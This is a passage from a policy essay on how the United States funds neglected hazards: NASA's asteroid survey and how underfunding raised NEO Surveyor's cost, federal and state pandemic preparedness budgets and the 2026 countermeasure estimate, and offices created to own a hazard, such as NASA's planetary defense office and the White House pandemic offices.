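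The first increase has another possible cause. *Defending Planet Earth* came out in early 2010 and gave examples of what larger budgets could achieve. NASA's request cited both the report and human exploration, and budget records don't show how much each contributed. Neither persuaded Congress immediately. NASA asked for $20.8 million for 2011 but received $7.8 million, then got the full amount a year later.

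The 2014 increase is better evidence for Dreier's view. The White House had already settled its request for 2014 when an 18-meter object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. Congress had yet to vote on the money, so the explosion may have helped win approval, although Congress had also approved the full request for 2012, well before the explosion.

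In 2017, NASA abandoned its plan to move an asteroid. Spending on everything except DART fell from $43.9 million that year to $35 million in 2018, then rose to $59 million in 2019. By then the search seems to have had enough other support to survive without the plan.

Congress gave planetary defense $10 million more than NASA had requested in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018, so the push clearly came from Congress. The motive is less certain. Dreier inferred from the timing that Congress wanted to fill a Maryland laboratory's gap between projects, but he offered no statement from a legislator. Members may simply have thought that someone should test deflection before the world needed it. If Dreier is right, one laboratory's gap between projects raised the planetary defense budget more than the first five years of the 2005 mandate did, as one would expect for a hazard without a constituency.

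Dreier wrote before the largest increase, from $135.5 million in 2023 to $296.7 million in 2024, and his explanation fits it less well. That money went to NEO Surveyor, which is unrelated to plans to send astronauts to asteroids. The increase followed repeated criticism of the missed target. In 2020 the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money to finish the survey, and NASA agreed. A 2022 law directed NASA to give NEO Surveyor priority. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, included planetary defense in their ten-year plan for planetary science for the first time. Public opinion can't explain the increase, because Pew found almost the same support for asteroid monitoring in 2023 as in 2018.

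The 2005 order probably did help bring in money, though that took about seventeen years. It gave auditors a numerical target to check every few years, and NASA kept missing it.

A more recent alarm had less visible effect. In January 2025, astronomers calculated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a more than 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and NASA alerted other parts of the government and the United Nations. By the end of February, further observations had made the chance negligible. In its 2026 budget request, published three months later, the White House asked for slightly more for the NEO Surveyor telescope than it had received in 2024, but construction was already well under way. The White House also asked for $38 million for searching, tracking and other work, $3 million less than in 2024, and proposed canceling a mission to study the asteroid Apophis.

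This was close to the harmless near miss that could help distinguish Posner's explanation from Wiener's. The White House asked for barely more money afterward, which fits Posner's better. But it was also trying to cut NASA's science budget by almost half, so keeping planetary defense funding nearly level may have been a sign of favor.

### How underfunding made NEO Surveyor more expensive

NEO Surveyor detects heat from asteroids warmed by the Sun. This lets it find objects too dark for ordinary telescopes, including many in the part of the sky near the Sun that ground telescopes can't observe. It began in 2016 as a study for a camera, and NASA gave the project its present form in 2020.

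Many planetary scientists were not keen on NEO Surveyor. NASA's science directorate mostly chooses missions for what they can teach about the solar system, while NEO Surveyor's main purpose is to warn people. A group that advises NASA on asteroids and comets reported that the mission had struggled to win selection because scientists did not see planetary defense as valuable. The National Academies had warned in 2019 that such projects were at a disadvantage when they competed with exploratory science for money. Support from voters did not help much because the competition took place inside NASA.

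The project received less than it had requested in 2021. For 2023, NASA projected that it would need $174.2 million, and it received $90 million. The estimates changed accordingly:

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $896 million to $991 million | February to June 2026 |
| November 2022 | $1,595 million | No later than June 2028 |

Giving a spacecraft project less money each year can raise its total cost, because a large part of that cost depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a telescope requires $800 million of parts and labor, plus $50 million a year to keep the core team and its test facilities. The total is $1 billion if the work takes four years, and $1.1 billion if a shortage of money stretches it to six. Prices and wages may also rise during the delay, and experienced engineers may leave, so the project has to train replacements.

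The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages NEO Surveyor, coped with its small 2023 budget by continuing the riskiest work on the instrument and postponing work on the rest of the spacecraft. It then had to renegotiate contracts with the two companies building the major parts, which added $136 million to the contracts' cost.

A lack of reserves can cause further delays. Engineers normally set money aside for problems they can't foresee, such as a part that fails a test. If a $2 million repair has to wait for next year's budget, hundreds of people may spend months working around it. A 2023 law capped most of the spending Congress sets each year, and NASA gave NEO Surveyor no cost reserves until 2025. In March 2025, the project's known risks were expected to cost more than the entire reserve.

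Some of the increase from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion probably had causes other than unstable funding. NASA made the lower estimate in 2021, before engineers had finished the preliminary design, and such early estimates are often too low. The Inspector General's auditors still named unstable funding as the cause of significant cost growth and delay. The increase was several times the $84 million that the project went without in 2023.

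This false economy makes political sense because an official who holds back $84 million this year can spend it on something else right away, while the extra cost falls on later budgets and perhaps on a different official. Posner's argument about short terms of office applies here to a project that the government had already decided to build.

### The record in late 2026

The last precise estimate is that astronomers had found 45 percent of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters by April 2025, up from 24 percent in September 2014. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* also puts the share at under half, out of about 25,000. If both figures are right, astronomers have found roughly 11,000 and must find about as many again to reach 90 percent. At the average pace since 2014, about two percentage points a year, that would take until about 2048. It could easily take longer, because the remaining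 asteroids tend to be the hardest to see.

NEO Surveyor should speed this up considerably. NASA expects it to reach the 90 percent goal within 10 to 12 years of starting operations. Universe Today reports a planned launch in September 2027, and Global Science's *Un nuovo 'investigatore' di asteroidi* says no earlier than that month. Both dates are ahead of the June 2028 commitment. If the telescope launches in September 2027 and works as intended, NASA should meet the 2005 goal between 2037 and 2039, nearly two decades after the deadline.

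Funding for this work has held up despite unusual pressure on NASA's science budget. The White House proposed cutting that budget by 47 percent for 2026, but still requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. Congress rejected almost all of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million, Kiraly (2026) reported for the Planetary Society in *You just saved NASA's budget*. Kiraly credited a campaign that sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages. The campaign shows that space science has organized supporters, but at most it helped win NEO Surveyor the extra $33.7 million, since the White House had never tried to cancel the telescope.

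The White House again asked Congress to cut NASA science by nearly half for 2027, according to Axios' *President's budget brings back NASA science cuts* (2026). *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) likened the plan to an extinction event for the agency's science program. The House Appropriations Committee rejected the deepest cuts and approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). The full House and the Senate could still change that figure.

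The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will also find many asteroids, though the planetary defense budget did not pay for its construction. Astronomers wanted it for many kinds of research because it can photograph the whole visible sky every few nights. At the 2002 hearing, the astronomer Joseph Burns predicted that the telescope, then a proposal, could find 90 percent of near-Earth objects down to 300 meters across. That falls short of the 140-meter goal but would cover the more destructive objects. The asteroid search thus benefits from a constituency that formed for other reasons, much as it benefited from plans for human exploration.

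### Is the survey still chronically underfunded?

Measured against the mandate, the survey was underfunded from 2006 to 2010, when NASA had no new money for a task that required new equipment. It remained underfunded for most of the next decade, because much of the budget's growth went to DART and nobody was building a telescope that could reach the goal. In 2021 and 2023, NEO Surveyor also received less than it needed. The shortfall was chronic, given how long it lasted and that it persisted under presidents and congressional majorities of both parties.

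NEO Surveyor, the main part of the survey, has had roughly the money it needs since 2024. In 2025 NASA planned to spend $571.8 million on it over 2026 and 2027. Congress has provided $300 million for 2026, and the House committee's figure for 2027 would bring the total to at least $583.7 million. The survey is still very late, but more money now could not recover the years NASA lost before it started building the telescope.

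The planned fall in the total, from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, is mostly due to the end of NEO Surveyor's construction. The telescope's share would drop from $305.5 million to $37.1 million because operating it costs far less than building it. The plan also comes from a budget request that assumed the same greatly reduced total for NASA science in every year through 2030, and Congress has already rejected that total for 2026.

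The plan contains no new planetary defense spacecraft after NEO Surveyor, although the National Academies have urged NASA to prepare a mission that could quickly fly past a threatening asteroid and inspect it. The 2005 mandate doesn't require such a mission, so the budget could satisfy the mandate and still leave the country poorly prepared to deflect any dangerous asteroid the survey finds.

Ground-based searching and tracking may be a more immediate problem. NEO Surveyor and Rubin should discover asteroids much faster than today's telescopes, and other telescopes will have to make many more observations to work out the new objects' orbits and properties. Officials at two observatories told the NASA Office of Inspector General that deferred maintenance had affected this work, and one of the observatories needs to replace two old cameras. Laboratories and contractors in several states have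 a reason to defend a spacecraft's budget until it is launched, but they gain much less from replacing a camera. For 2028, NASA planned $44 million for all planetary defense work other than NEO Surveyor, which would buy less than the $40.5 million it had in 2014.

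## Budget records: pandemic preparedness between emergencies

The United States funds its work on pandemics in two ways. Regular appropriations pay every year for laboratories, health department staff and medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs, tests and equipment that a government develops or stores for a health emergency. Supplemental appropriations usually come after an outbreak has started. Since 2001, Congress has passed them for anthrax, two kinds of flu, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

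Money for pandemic preparedness passes through so many agencies that totals are hard to find. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative research group, wrote that the federal government had no clear figure for its spending on health security, and cited an outside estimate of about $13.6 billion for one year. The fullest record is for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which passes most of its domestic budget on to states, cities and other partners.

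### What each emergency brought

The table below shows money Congress added because of emergencies. The 2002 figure comes from *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. The figures for H1N1 and later emergencies come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). The first two rows cover several agencies, and the rest cover only CDC.

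| Emergency | Extra money | When Congress acted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | $2.9 billion | January 2002 | State grants became annual, then shrank |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005 | About $6 billion | December 2005 and June 2006 | Mostly one-time purchases and factory capacity |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | $2.0 billion | June 2009 | Included $1.4 billion in one-time grants to states and localities |
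| Ebola, 2014 | $1.77 billion | December 2014 | Available until September 2019 |
| Zika, 2016 | $394 million | September 2016 | Available until September 2017 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | More than $65 billion | From March 2020 | Officials began canceling grants in March 2025 |

Congress took about three months to respond to the anthrax letters. Money for Ebola came about nine months after Guinea reported the outbreak, and money for Zika came about seven months after the White House asked for it. Hurricane relief doesn't usually wait this long, because the government has a standing fund for natural disasters. The government did not invoke the disaster-relief law for H1N1, Ebola or Zika, so most of the response to each had to wait for a supplemental appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security*.

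Congress tried to fix this by creating a CDC reserve fund for outbreaks in fiscal year 2019. The fund held $541.3 million in March 2026, which would have covered the whole Zika appropriation but less than a third of the Ebola one. Regular appropriations have added only $10 million to $85 million a year, and two COVID-19 laws have added more than twice as much as all the regular appropriations combined. An older Public Health Emergency Fund has a balance of $56,508.

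### The state grants between emergencies

CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants provide the closest thing to a continuous budget record. Since 2002 they have been state health departments' main source of money for preparing for outbreaks, disasters and attacks. *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments* describes seven regional teams that North Carolina set up in December 2001, each serving an average of twelve local health departments.

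| Fiscal year | Grants, in millions | In 2025 dollars, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 | $1,680 |
| 2013 | $666 | $920 |
| 2016 | $651 | $870 |
| 2025 | $735 | $735 |
| 2026 | $735 | slightly less than $735 |

The figures for 2002 and 2016 come from Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). The 2013 figure is an estimate, and the earlier numbers may include a few small related programs. The inflation adjustment uses consumer prices, which rose about 80 percent between 2002 and 2025.

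Preparedness grants to states fell 31 percent between 2002 and 2016, before adjusting for inflation, despite H1N1, Ebola and Zika. After COVID-19 they were 13 percent higher than in 2016, but prices had risen by about a third, so the grants bought less than they had before the pandemic. In 2025 they were worth less than half their 2002 value after inflation. Funding for a separate program that prepares hospitals fell even more, from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2016. The program's main grants received $240 million in 2026.

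National totals don't show how sharply some states' grants changed from year to year. *Public Health Preparedness* lists the grants by state for 2002 to 2007. Alabama's fell from $15.6 million in 2003 to $12.9 million in 2004, rose to $14.8 million in 2006, and fell to $13.0 million in 2007. A health department that hired people with the 2006 grant would have needed to find about an eighth of their pay elsewhere the next year.

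Some decline after 2002 was reasonable. Many laboratories spent the first grants on equipment and computer networks, which they didn't have to buy again every year. This could explain a drop in the first few years, but it doesn't explain well why the grants were still losing value two decades later, when much of that equipment would have needed replacing. General budget cuts also played a part. In 2013, across-the-board cuts unrelated to pandemics took CDC's main budget to its lowest level between 2011 and 2026.

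### How much of the cycle is real?

People who work on pandemics often describe a cycle of panic and neglect. Adding emergency response spending to preparedness spending exaggerates this cycle. Suppose a country spends $1 billion a year on preparedness, and in the fifth year an epidemic forces it to spend another $10 billion on treatment and tests. Total spending would rise to $11 billion and then fall back to $1 billion, although preparedness spending never changed. The fall would occur because the country no longer needed the extra treatment and tests.

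Accounting methods can produce a false cycle too. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, added up federal spending on civilian biodefense, excluding money meant only for pandemic flu. In their figures, spending jumped from $5.5 billion in 2008 to $8.2 billion in 2009 and fell to $5.7 billion in 2010. About 80 percent of the jump came from Project BioShield, a program that buys countermeasures with no other market. Congress had set aside $5.6 billion for it in 2004 and released the last $2.2 billion in 2009, for use over five years. Without BioShield, the total stayed between $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion every year from 2006 to 2013.

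Other regular budgets also look steadier than the cycle would suggest. CDC's main public health budget stayed mostly between $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021. It rose by 9 percent in 2022 and 11 percent in 2023, as expected after a pandemic, then held nearly level instead of falling. By 2026, however, inflation had erased roughly the whole increase. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* put the fall in overall health security funding since 2010 at about $1 billion, or around 7 percent if the total was near the Heritage Foundation's figure.

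The regular budgets therefore show slow, uneven erosion more than boom and bust. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that CDC's funding for prevention and preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, spent more on prevention. Olson's theory might explain the difference, since universities and scientists lobby for research money every year, but Congress may simply have thought research more useful.

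State and local health departments do experience the cycle, because they use emergency money for everyday work. The largest part of the COVID-19 grants that the federal government tried to take back in 2025, about $8.9 billion, supported disease surveillance, laboratory operations and other core functions. Congress had also used a COVID-19 law to fund general public health staff and data systems. This was preparedness spending even though it came from emergency funding, and it was temporary.

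### What stopping and starting does

Suppose an outbreak brings a health department a $3 million grant to spend over three years, enough to employ ten people at $100,000 each. Hiring and training them takes the first year. In the last six months, some of them leave for jobs that aren't about to end. The department is therefore at full strength for perhaps eighteen months of the three years the grant pays for. When the grant runs out, the department's regular budget can keep two of the ten. If another outbreak comes five years later, the department has to recruit and train eight people during the outbreak.

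The same $3 million spread over all eight years would have kept nearly four trained people through both outbreaks. The department would have had fewer staff for the first outbreak, but it would never have had to start from two people.

CDC's Public Health Infrastructure Grant, worth $5 billion over five years, helps 107 health departments hire and keep staff. Roughly $3.5 billion of the money came from a single COVID-19 law, and the grant period ends on November 30, 2027. The Congressional Research Service warns that money may no longer be available for employees funded by the grant after that date. State and local health departments were short of about 80,000 full-time workers before COVID-19, according to *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Trust for America's Health.

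Manufacturers face a similar problem, because the government may be the only customer for an anthrax antitoxin or a smallpox drug. Suppose a company spends $30 million a year to keep open a factory that makes one of these products, and a government order brings in $150 million after other expenses. That order covers the factory for five years. If Congress delays the next order two years beyond that, the company loses $60 million, and it may close the factory rather than take that risk. The next supplier would need to build a new one and win approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could take years.

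Stockpiles also need constant spending just to stay the same size. If a stockpile holds $5 billion worth of drugs that last five years, replacing what expires costs $1 billion a year. That equals the entire 2026 appropriation for the Strategic National Stockpile, which also has to pay for storage and new products.

New products come from BARDA, an agency that pays companies to develop countermeasures. BARDA and Project BioShield typically fund development and the first purchases, and the stockpile is supposed to take over once the FDA has approved a product. By March 2026, BARDA's investments had led to 110 FDA approvals and clearances, up from 86 in January 2024. Not all of these products are needed in the stockpile, but as many as thirteen are expected to move there by 2029, including two that already have. Successful research therefore raises the cost of the stockpile, and Congress has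 to approve that money separately. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the US health department that runs BARDA and the stockpile, says the stockpile's budget hasn't kept up. It warns that products without a commercial market may disappear, which would waste what the government spent to develop them. ASPR has an obvious interest in a larger budget, and its warning is a forecast rather than a count of products already lost.

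### The official estimate of July 2026

ASPR's warning comes from its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which it prepared with CDC, NIH and the FDA. The report is the government's most detailed statement of what readiness would cost. Federal law requires an update every March 15, but the previous edition dates from March 2024. The agencies estimated that countermeasures would need $66.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the White House proposed for 2026, it would fall about $33.5 billion short.

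The whole gap falls in the last three years, because the estimate for 2025 uses what Congress appropriated and the one for 2026 uses what the White House proposed. For 2027 to 2029, the agencies would need $53.5 billion and receive $20 billion, as CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported. (CIDRAP is an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota.) Here is how the shortfall divides:

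| Agency | Estimated need, 2025–2029 | Gap at proposed 2026 levels |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including Project BioShield | $37.1 billion | $27.9 billion |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $8.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| NIH | $17.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| CDC | $3.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| FDA | $1.2 billion | none |

The agencies' experts estimated the spending needed to meet the government's own goals, deliberately without weighing competing priorities. They also left out supplemental appropriations. John Knox, the official leading ASPR, wrote in the opening letter that the plan did not replace the president's budget request.

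For 2027, ASPR estimated that BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile needed about $15.8 billion. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* includes about $2.6 billion for the corresponding lines, a sixth as much, although some salaries moved to another line. Knox signed the justification for that budget too. He had no real choice, since agency heads are expected to defend the president's budget in public. Neither ASPR's estimate of need nor the president's spending proposal is a neutral measure of what the country should spend.

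The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Congress gave ASPR considerably more for 2026 than the White House had proposed, including $1 billion for the stockpile instead of $750 million. Keeping ASPR's countermeasure budget at the level Congress provided would shrink the gap by about $2 billion, to roughly $31.5 billion. Countermeasures would still be badly underfunded relative to the official estimate of need, and ASPR says that appropriations have never met all of its requirements.

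It is less clear whether the government could spend the full amount well. BARDA's budget would rise from $1.8 billion in the 2026 proposal to $13.7 billion in 2027, then drop to $8.5 billion in 2028. BARDA would have to review, sign and supervise a huge number of new contracts within a year. Prashant Yadav, an expert on the supply of countermeasures, told CIDRAP that the budget didn't set out a cohesive plan. He thought having so many agencies involved kept the government from setting clear priorities, which would matter most if Congress provided only part of the money.

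### Cuts that officials chose

The erosion of the state grants fits the theory of neglect fairly well, because Congress could leave the amount unchanged while prices rose, and few voters would notice. In 2025, by contrast, the government made large cuts openly and gave reasons for them.

The health department froze hiring on January 20, 2025, and eliminated thousands of jobs over the year. Feller (2025) reports in *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* that CDC lost about a quarter of its workforce. In late March the department announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in COVID-era money that CDC administered, along with about $1 billion in grants for mental health and addiction. It argued that the pandemic was over. Katherine Wells, the public health director in Lubbock, Texas, told McKillop and colleagues that with six months' notice she could have found ways to continue some of the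 work.

In August 2025 the health department announced that it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other kinds of vaccines. Many vaccine scientists disagreed, partly because companies can redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new virus very quickly. In early 2026, NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began shifting its priorities away from biodefense and pandemic preparedness, toward diseases that currently affect Americans.

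Priorities can change without a budget cut. The July estimate still shows NIH's spending on countermeasures rising from $2.9 billion in 2025 to $3.5 billion in the 2026 proposal. In September 2026, CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reported on an agreement to move NIH research money to military biodefense programs. Moving that money would weaken civilian research, but it would hardly mean neglecting biological threats.

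Posner's minister neglects a warning system because it gets no attention and the money would win more votes elsewhere. Kennedy and his officials did give preparedness their attention, and argued that certain vaccines were a bad investment, that emergency grants should end with the emergency, and that states should do more for themselves. ASPR's 2027 budget justification (2026) says the agency wants to eliminate "Federal-State redundancies in preparedness and response." Even if these are terrible decisions, the explanation for them is what the officials believed, and opponents can try to change them through elections, courts and argument. Making voters more aware of pandemics might not help much if they disagree about what to do.

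Deliberate cuts aren't always easy to distinguish from neglect. Cutting a pandemic program is probably easier when voters have stopped thinking about pandemics, and support for prevention spending had fallen somewhat by 2023. An official may also call a program redundant mainly to save money for other things. The clearest sign of a deliberate decision is that someone announces it, defends it and keeps to it under criticism. A budget that loses value because nobody adjusts it for inflation more likely reflects neglect.

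Congress rejected most of the cuts that the White House proposed for 2026, which would have reduced CDC's budget by about half and its emergency preparedness funding by 52 percent. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that the law President Trump signed on February 3, 2026, gave CDC about $9.2 billion, almost the same as the year before, and kept the state grants at $735 million. ASPR (2026) lists increases for BARDA, from $1,015 million to $1,050 million, and for Project BioShield, from $825 million to $850 million.

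Congress also tried to make sure that agencies spent the money as intended. The law set the amounts for more than 160 CDC programs; previously, those amounts had appeared only in an accompanying statement. It required the health department to give sixty days' notice before moving CDC programs elsewhere and three days' notice before ending a grant. These rules address the risk that an agency will fail to deliver a program Congress has funded, which the usual account of appropriations leaves out. By May 13, 2026, the health department had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent. Courts had blocked its March 2025 cancellations for the states that sued. The appropriations did not bring back all the people who had left.

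Preparedness appears to have some political constituency. About 80 percent of CDC's domestic budget goes to states, localities, health systems and community groups, so every member of Congress represents people who depend on it. Those people have enough influence to protect existing funding from a sudden cut, but they haven't had enough to make it keep up with inflation or to raise the state grants close to the $1 billion a year that Trust for America's Health wants.

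The White House again asked for cuts for 2027. ASPR would receive $3.3 billion, $355 million less than in 2026. The request would eliminate the hospital preparedness grants and the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers that cost $6.2 million. BARDA's budget line would fall from $1,050 million to $654 million, though about $105 million of the difference would move to a new line for salaries. The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line would rise from $10 million to $327 million, with plans focused on making more drugs and drug ingredients in the United States. That could help in a pandemic that cut off imports. It would also serve the administration's trade policy and bring factory jobs, so it is another example of a preparedness budget growing when it offers immediate benefits.

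### The international record

Other countries have also been slow to pay for what their experts recommended. In 2021 a panel set up by the G20 group of large economies said preventing another pandemic would take at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding. It wanted $10 billion of this to go through a new global fund. The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund in 2022, and by late 2024 donors had pledged roughly $3 billion in total, less than a third of what the panel wanted the fund to receive in a single year.

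The fund is only one of many channels. *Follow the money* counted more than $165 billion in international funding for preparedness and for building health systems between 2016 and 2022, or about $24 billion a year. The amounts were fairly stable, which counts against a simple cycle of panic and neglect. But the definition was broad, and only about half of the money clearly matched the capacities that the World Health Organization (WHO) checks when it evaluates a country's preparedness. The share going to immunization also rose from 15 percent in 2021 to 40 percent in 2022 because of COVID-19 vaccinations, so some of the money counted as preparedness funded emergency response.

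The United States withdrew from the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered it. He said the organization had mishandled COVID-19 and demanded unfairly large payments from the United States. The United States had been the largest donor to the WHO, which helps countries with weak health systems detect outbreaks early. If detection is a weaker-link good, losing a dollar of funding in those countries does the most harm to everyone else.

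## Comparing government offices created to own a hazard

Governments sometimes create an office to deal with a neglected hazard. The hope is that the hazard will get steady funding once an office has the duty to reduce it, a budget line for the work and enough standing in government to ask for more money. The office's staff would defend its budget every year, as career officers defend a navy's. They would also stay longer than most ministers, which should help if Posner is right that short terms of office cause neglect. Six offices created for asteroids, pandemics and AI provide a rough test of this idea.

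### NASA's planetary defense office

In 2014, one full-time employee ran NASA's whole asteroid program. That September, the agency's Inspector General criticized the program's weak oversight and lack of milestones, and called for a bigger staff. John Grunsfeld, NASA's science chief, promised to fix the problems, according to The Herald's *NASA inspector blasts asteroid protection program*. Officials then used the audit to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016.

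The new office has wider duties than the old program did. It pays for asteroid searches, warns the rest of the government about possible impacts, and works with other agencies and countries. But from 2016 on, its seven or eight staff averaged the equivalent of only about 4.5 full-time employees. After its first director retired in 2025, the office went back to one full-time civil servant, with fewer than ten others helping part-time, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*.

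In its 2025 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General attributed much of the planetary defense office's weakness to its place within NASA. The office is one of four in the Planetary Science Division. The other three do exploratory science to learn about the solar system, while planetary defense is applied science meant to protect people. In 2023 the division's main flight program had $1,062.5 million, nearly eight times the $135.5 million for planetary defense. The audit cites the Perseverance Mars rover as one of the high-profile projects that had put planetary defense at a disadvantage in competing for money.

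Two groups inside NASA tried to change this. In July 2023 the agency's policy office drafted an independent review, attributing the problem to low priority, competition from bigger missions and a shortage of staff, among other causes. NASA never released the review because officials expected resistance from the science directorate and the agency's leaders. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office. The planetary defense office had meanwhile written its own plan, asking for a deputy director and a higher rank for the director. It discussed the plan with science managers in March 2024, but they had not acted on it by January 2025. One official told the auditors that the director's responsibilities justified the higher rank but that other positions had priority.

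A staff shortage also made it harder to ask for money. Science managers wanted a detailed long-term plan before they committed funds, but the planetary defense office had trouble writing one without knowing how much money to expect. It also had to track 42 tasks in NASA's asteroid strategy with the equivalent of about three full-time employees.

Most of this happened while the planetary defense budget was growing, so it matters whether the office or the money came first. The budget grew about elevenfold between 2009 and 2014, before the office existed. It grew about sixfold between 2016 and 2024, but nearly all of that increase went to spacecraft. Congress paid for DART before NASA had formally proposed it, and the division's flight program, rather than the planetary defense office, manages NEO Surveyor. If having an office brings in money, the effect should be easiest to see in the remaining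 everyday work, such as searching and tracking, but that work received slightly less in 2024 than in 2016.

The office has made more progress on warnings and cooperation. In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for telling the government about a possible impact. By the time of the alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4, it had written rules about whom to notify. It also had formal agreements on planetary defense with four other federal agencies, up from two partnerships in 2014. These improvements probably cost little, so a comparison of budgets would not show them.

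### White House pandemic offices

Kenneth Bernard, a doctor, joined the Clinton White House in 1998 to work on international health. He came to lead a new health office at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security and foreign policy. Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies* (2020) recounts what happened next:

- George W. Bush's administration closed the office, then brought Bernard back to reopen it after the anthrax attacks of 2001.
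- Barack Obama's administration closed it again and divided its work among three other NSC offices. It set up a new one after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.
- Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, closed that one in 2018.

Presidents of both parties closed these offices, so partisanship doesn't explain the closures well. Bernard blamed the habits of national security officials, who learn a great deal about wars and weapons and very little about disease. NASA has a similar problem, because planetary defense also sits inside an organization with a different main purpose. Bernard was talking about his own former job, but the pattern of closing the office in quiet times and reopening it after an emergency doesn't depend on his opinion. Posner and Wiener would both expect that pattern.

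People still disagree about what happened in 2018. According to CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, the administration dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, and abolished his post one day after the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed a new Ebola outbreak. Tim Morrison replied in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (2020) that the administration had merged three overlapping offices into one to shrink an NSC staff that had grown to nearly 400. Morrison, who led the merged office, credited its staff with drafting a national biodefense strategy and coordinating the American response to Ebola in Congo.

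Both accounts may be largely right. The work went on, but no senior White House official was now responsible for pandemics alone. Beth Cameron, who led the office under Obama, told Roll Call that its purpose was to save time at the start of an outbreak, when officials might otherwise lose days getting someone's attention. Nobody can show that a separate office would have improved the response to COVID-19.

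After COVID-19, Congress tried to make such an office permanent by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in a December 2022 act. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* makes the director the president's main adviser on pandemics and a member of the NSC, and requires the director to consult the White House budget office. The director has far more standing than NASA's planetary defense director, but the job is mainly to advise and coordinate. The law limits the office to 25 employees, and the section that creates it doesn't specify any funding.

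The office became fully operational under President Biden, though accounts of its size differ. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that it had more than 20 experts, while Time reported a staff of 18 in January 2025. More than half of them were leaving as Trump took office. He inherited six staff, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025. Across the White House, as many as thirty people worked on biological threats by the end of Biden's term, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*. After the cuts, at times nobody worked only on biosecurity.

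In July 2026, during another large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the White House put Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, in charge of the empty pandemic office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reported that she had no staff there, although the National Security Council also appointed one specialist. A White House spokesperson said that three of the president's councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. On November 30 the administration also made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner*. Unless the White House has hired more people since July, the pandemic office now has at most a part-time director.

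The office therefore still exists under the 2022 law, but it has no staff. The law still has some value, since a president could restaff the office without having to create it again, and critics can point to a legal duty that the White House isn't meeting. But leaving the office empty also does harm. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules, due within 180 days, for research that could make diseases more dangerous. More than a year later the rules were still unfinished, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving.

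There is no sign that leaving the office empty reduced preparedness funding. Congress kept the states' preparedness grants at the same level in 2026. One year is little evidence, and Congress was resisting the president's cuts to many health programs at the time. But these grants evidently had support outside the White House.

### BARDA and its suppliers

Unlike the White House office, BARDA has money to give out, which it uses to pay companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. The agency grew out of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. Congress renewed that law in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). Many of the law's provisions were due to expire in September 2023, and Congress has temporarily extended several of them. BARDA has continued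 through four changes of president.

Olson's theory helps explain why an agency like this might last. If it gave 50 companies an average of $20 million a year each, or $1 billion in total, a 10 percent cut would cost the average company $2 million a year, enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Here the small group with a lot to lose would lobby for prevention, whereas in Olson's own examples it usually wanted a tariff or a tax break.

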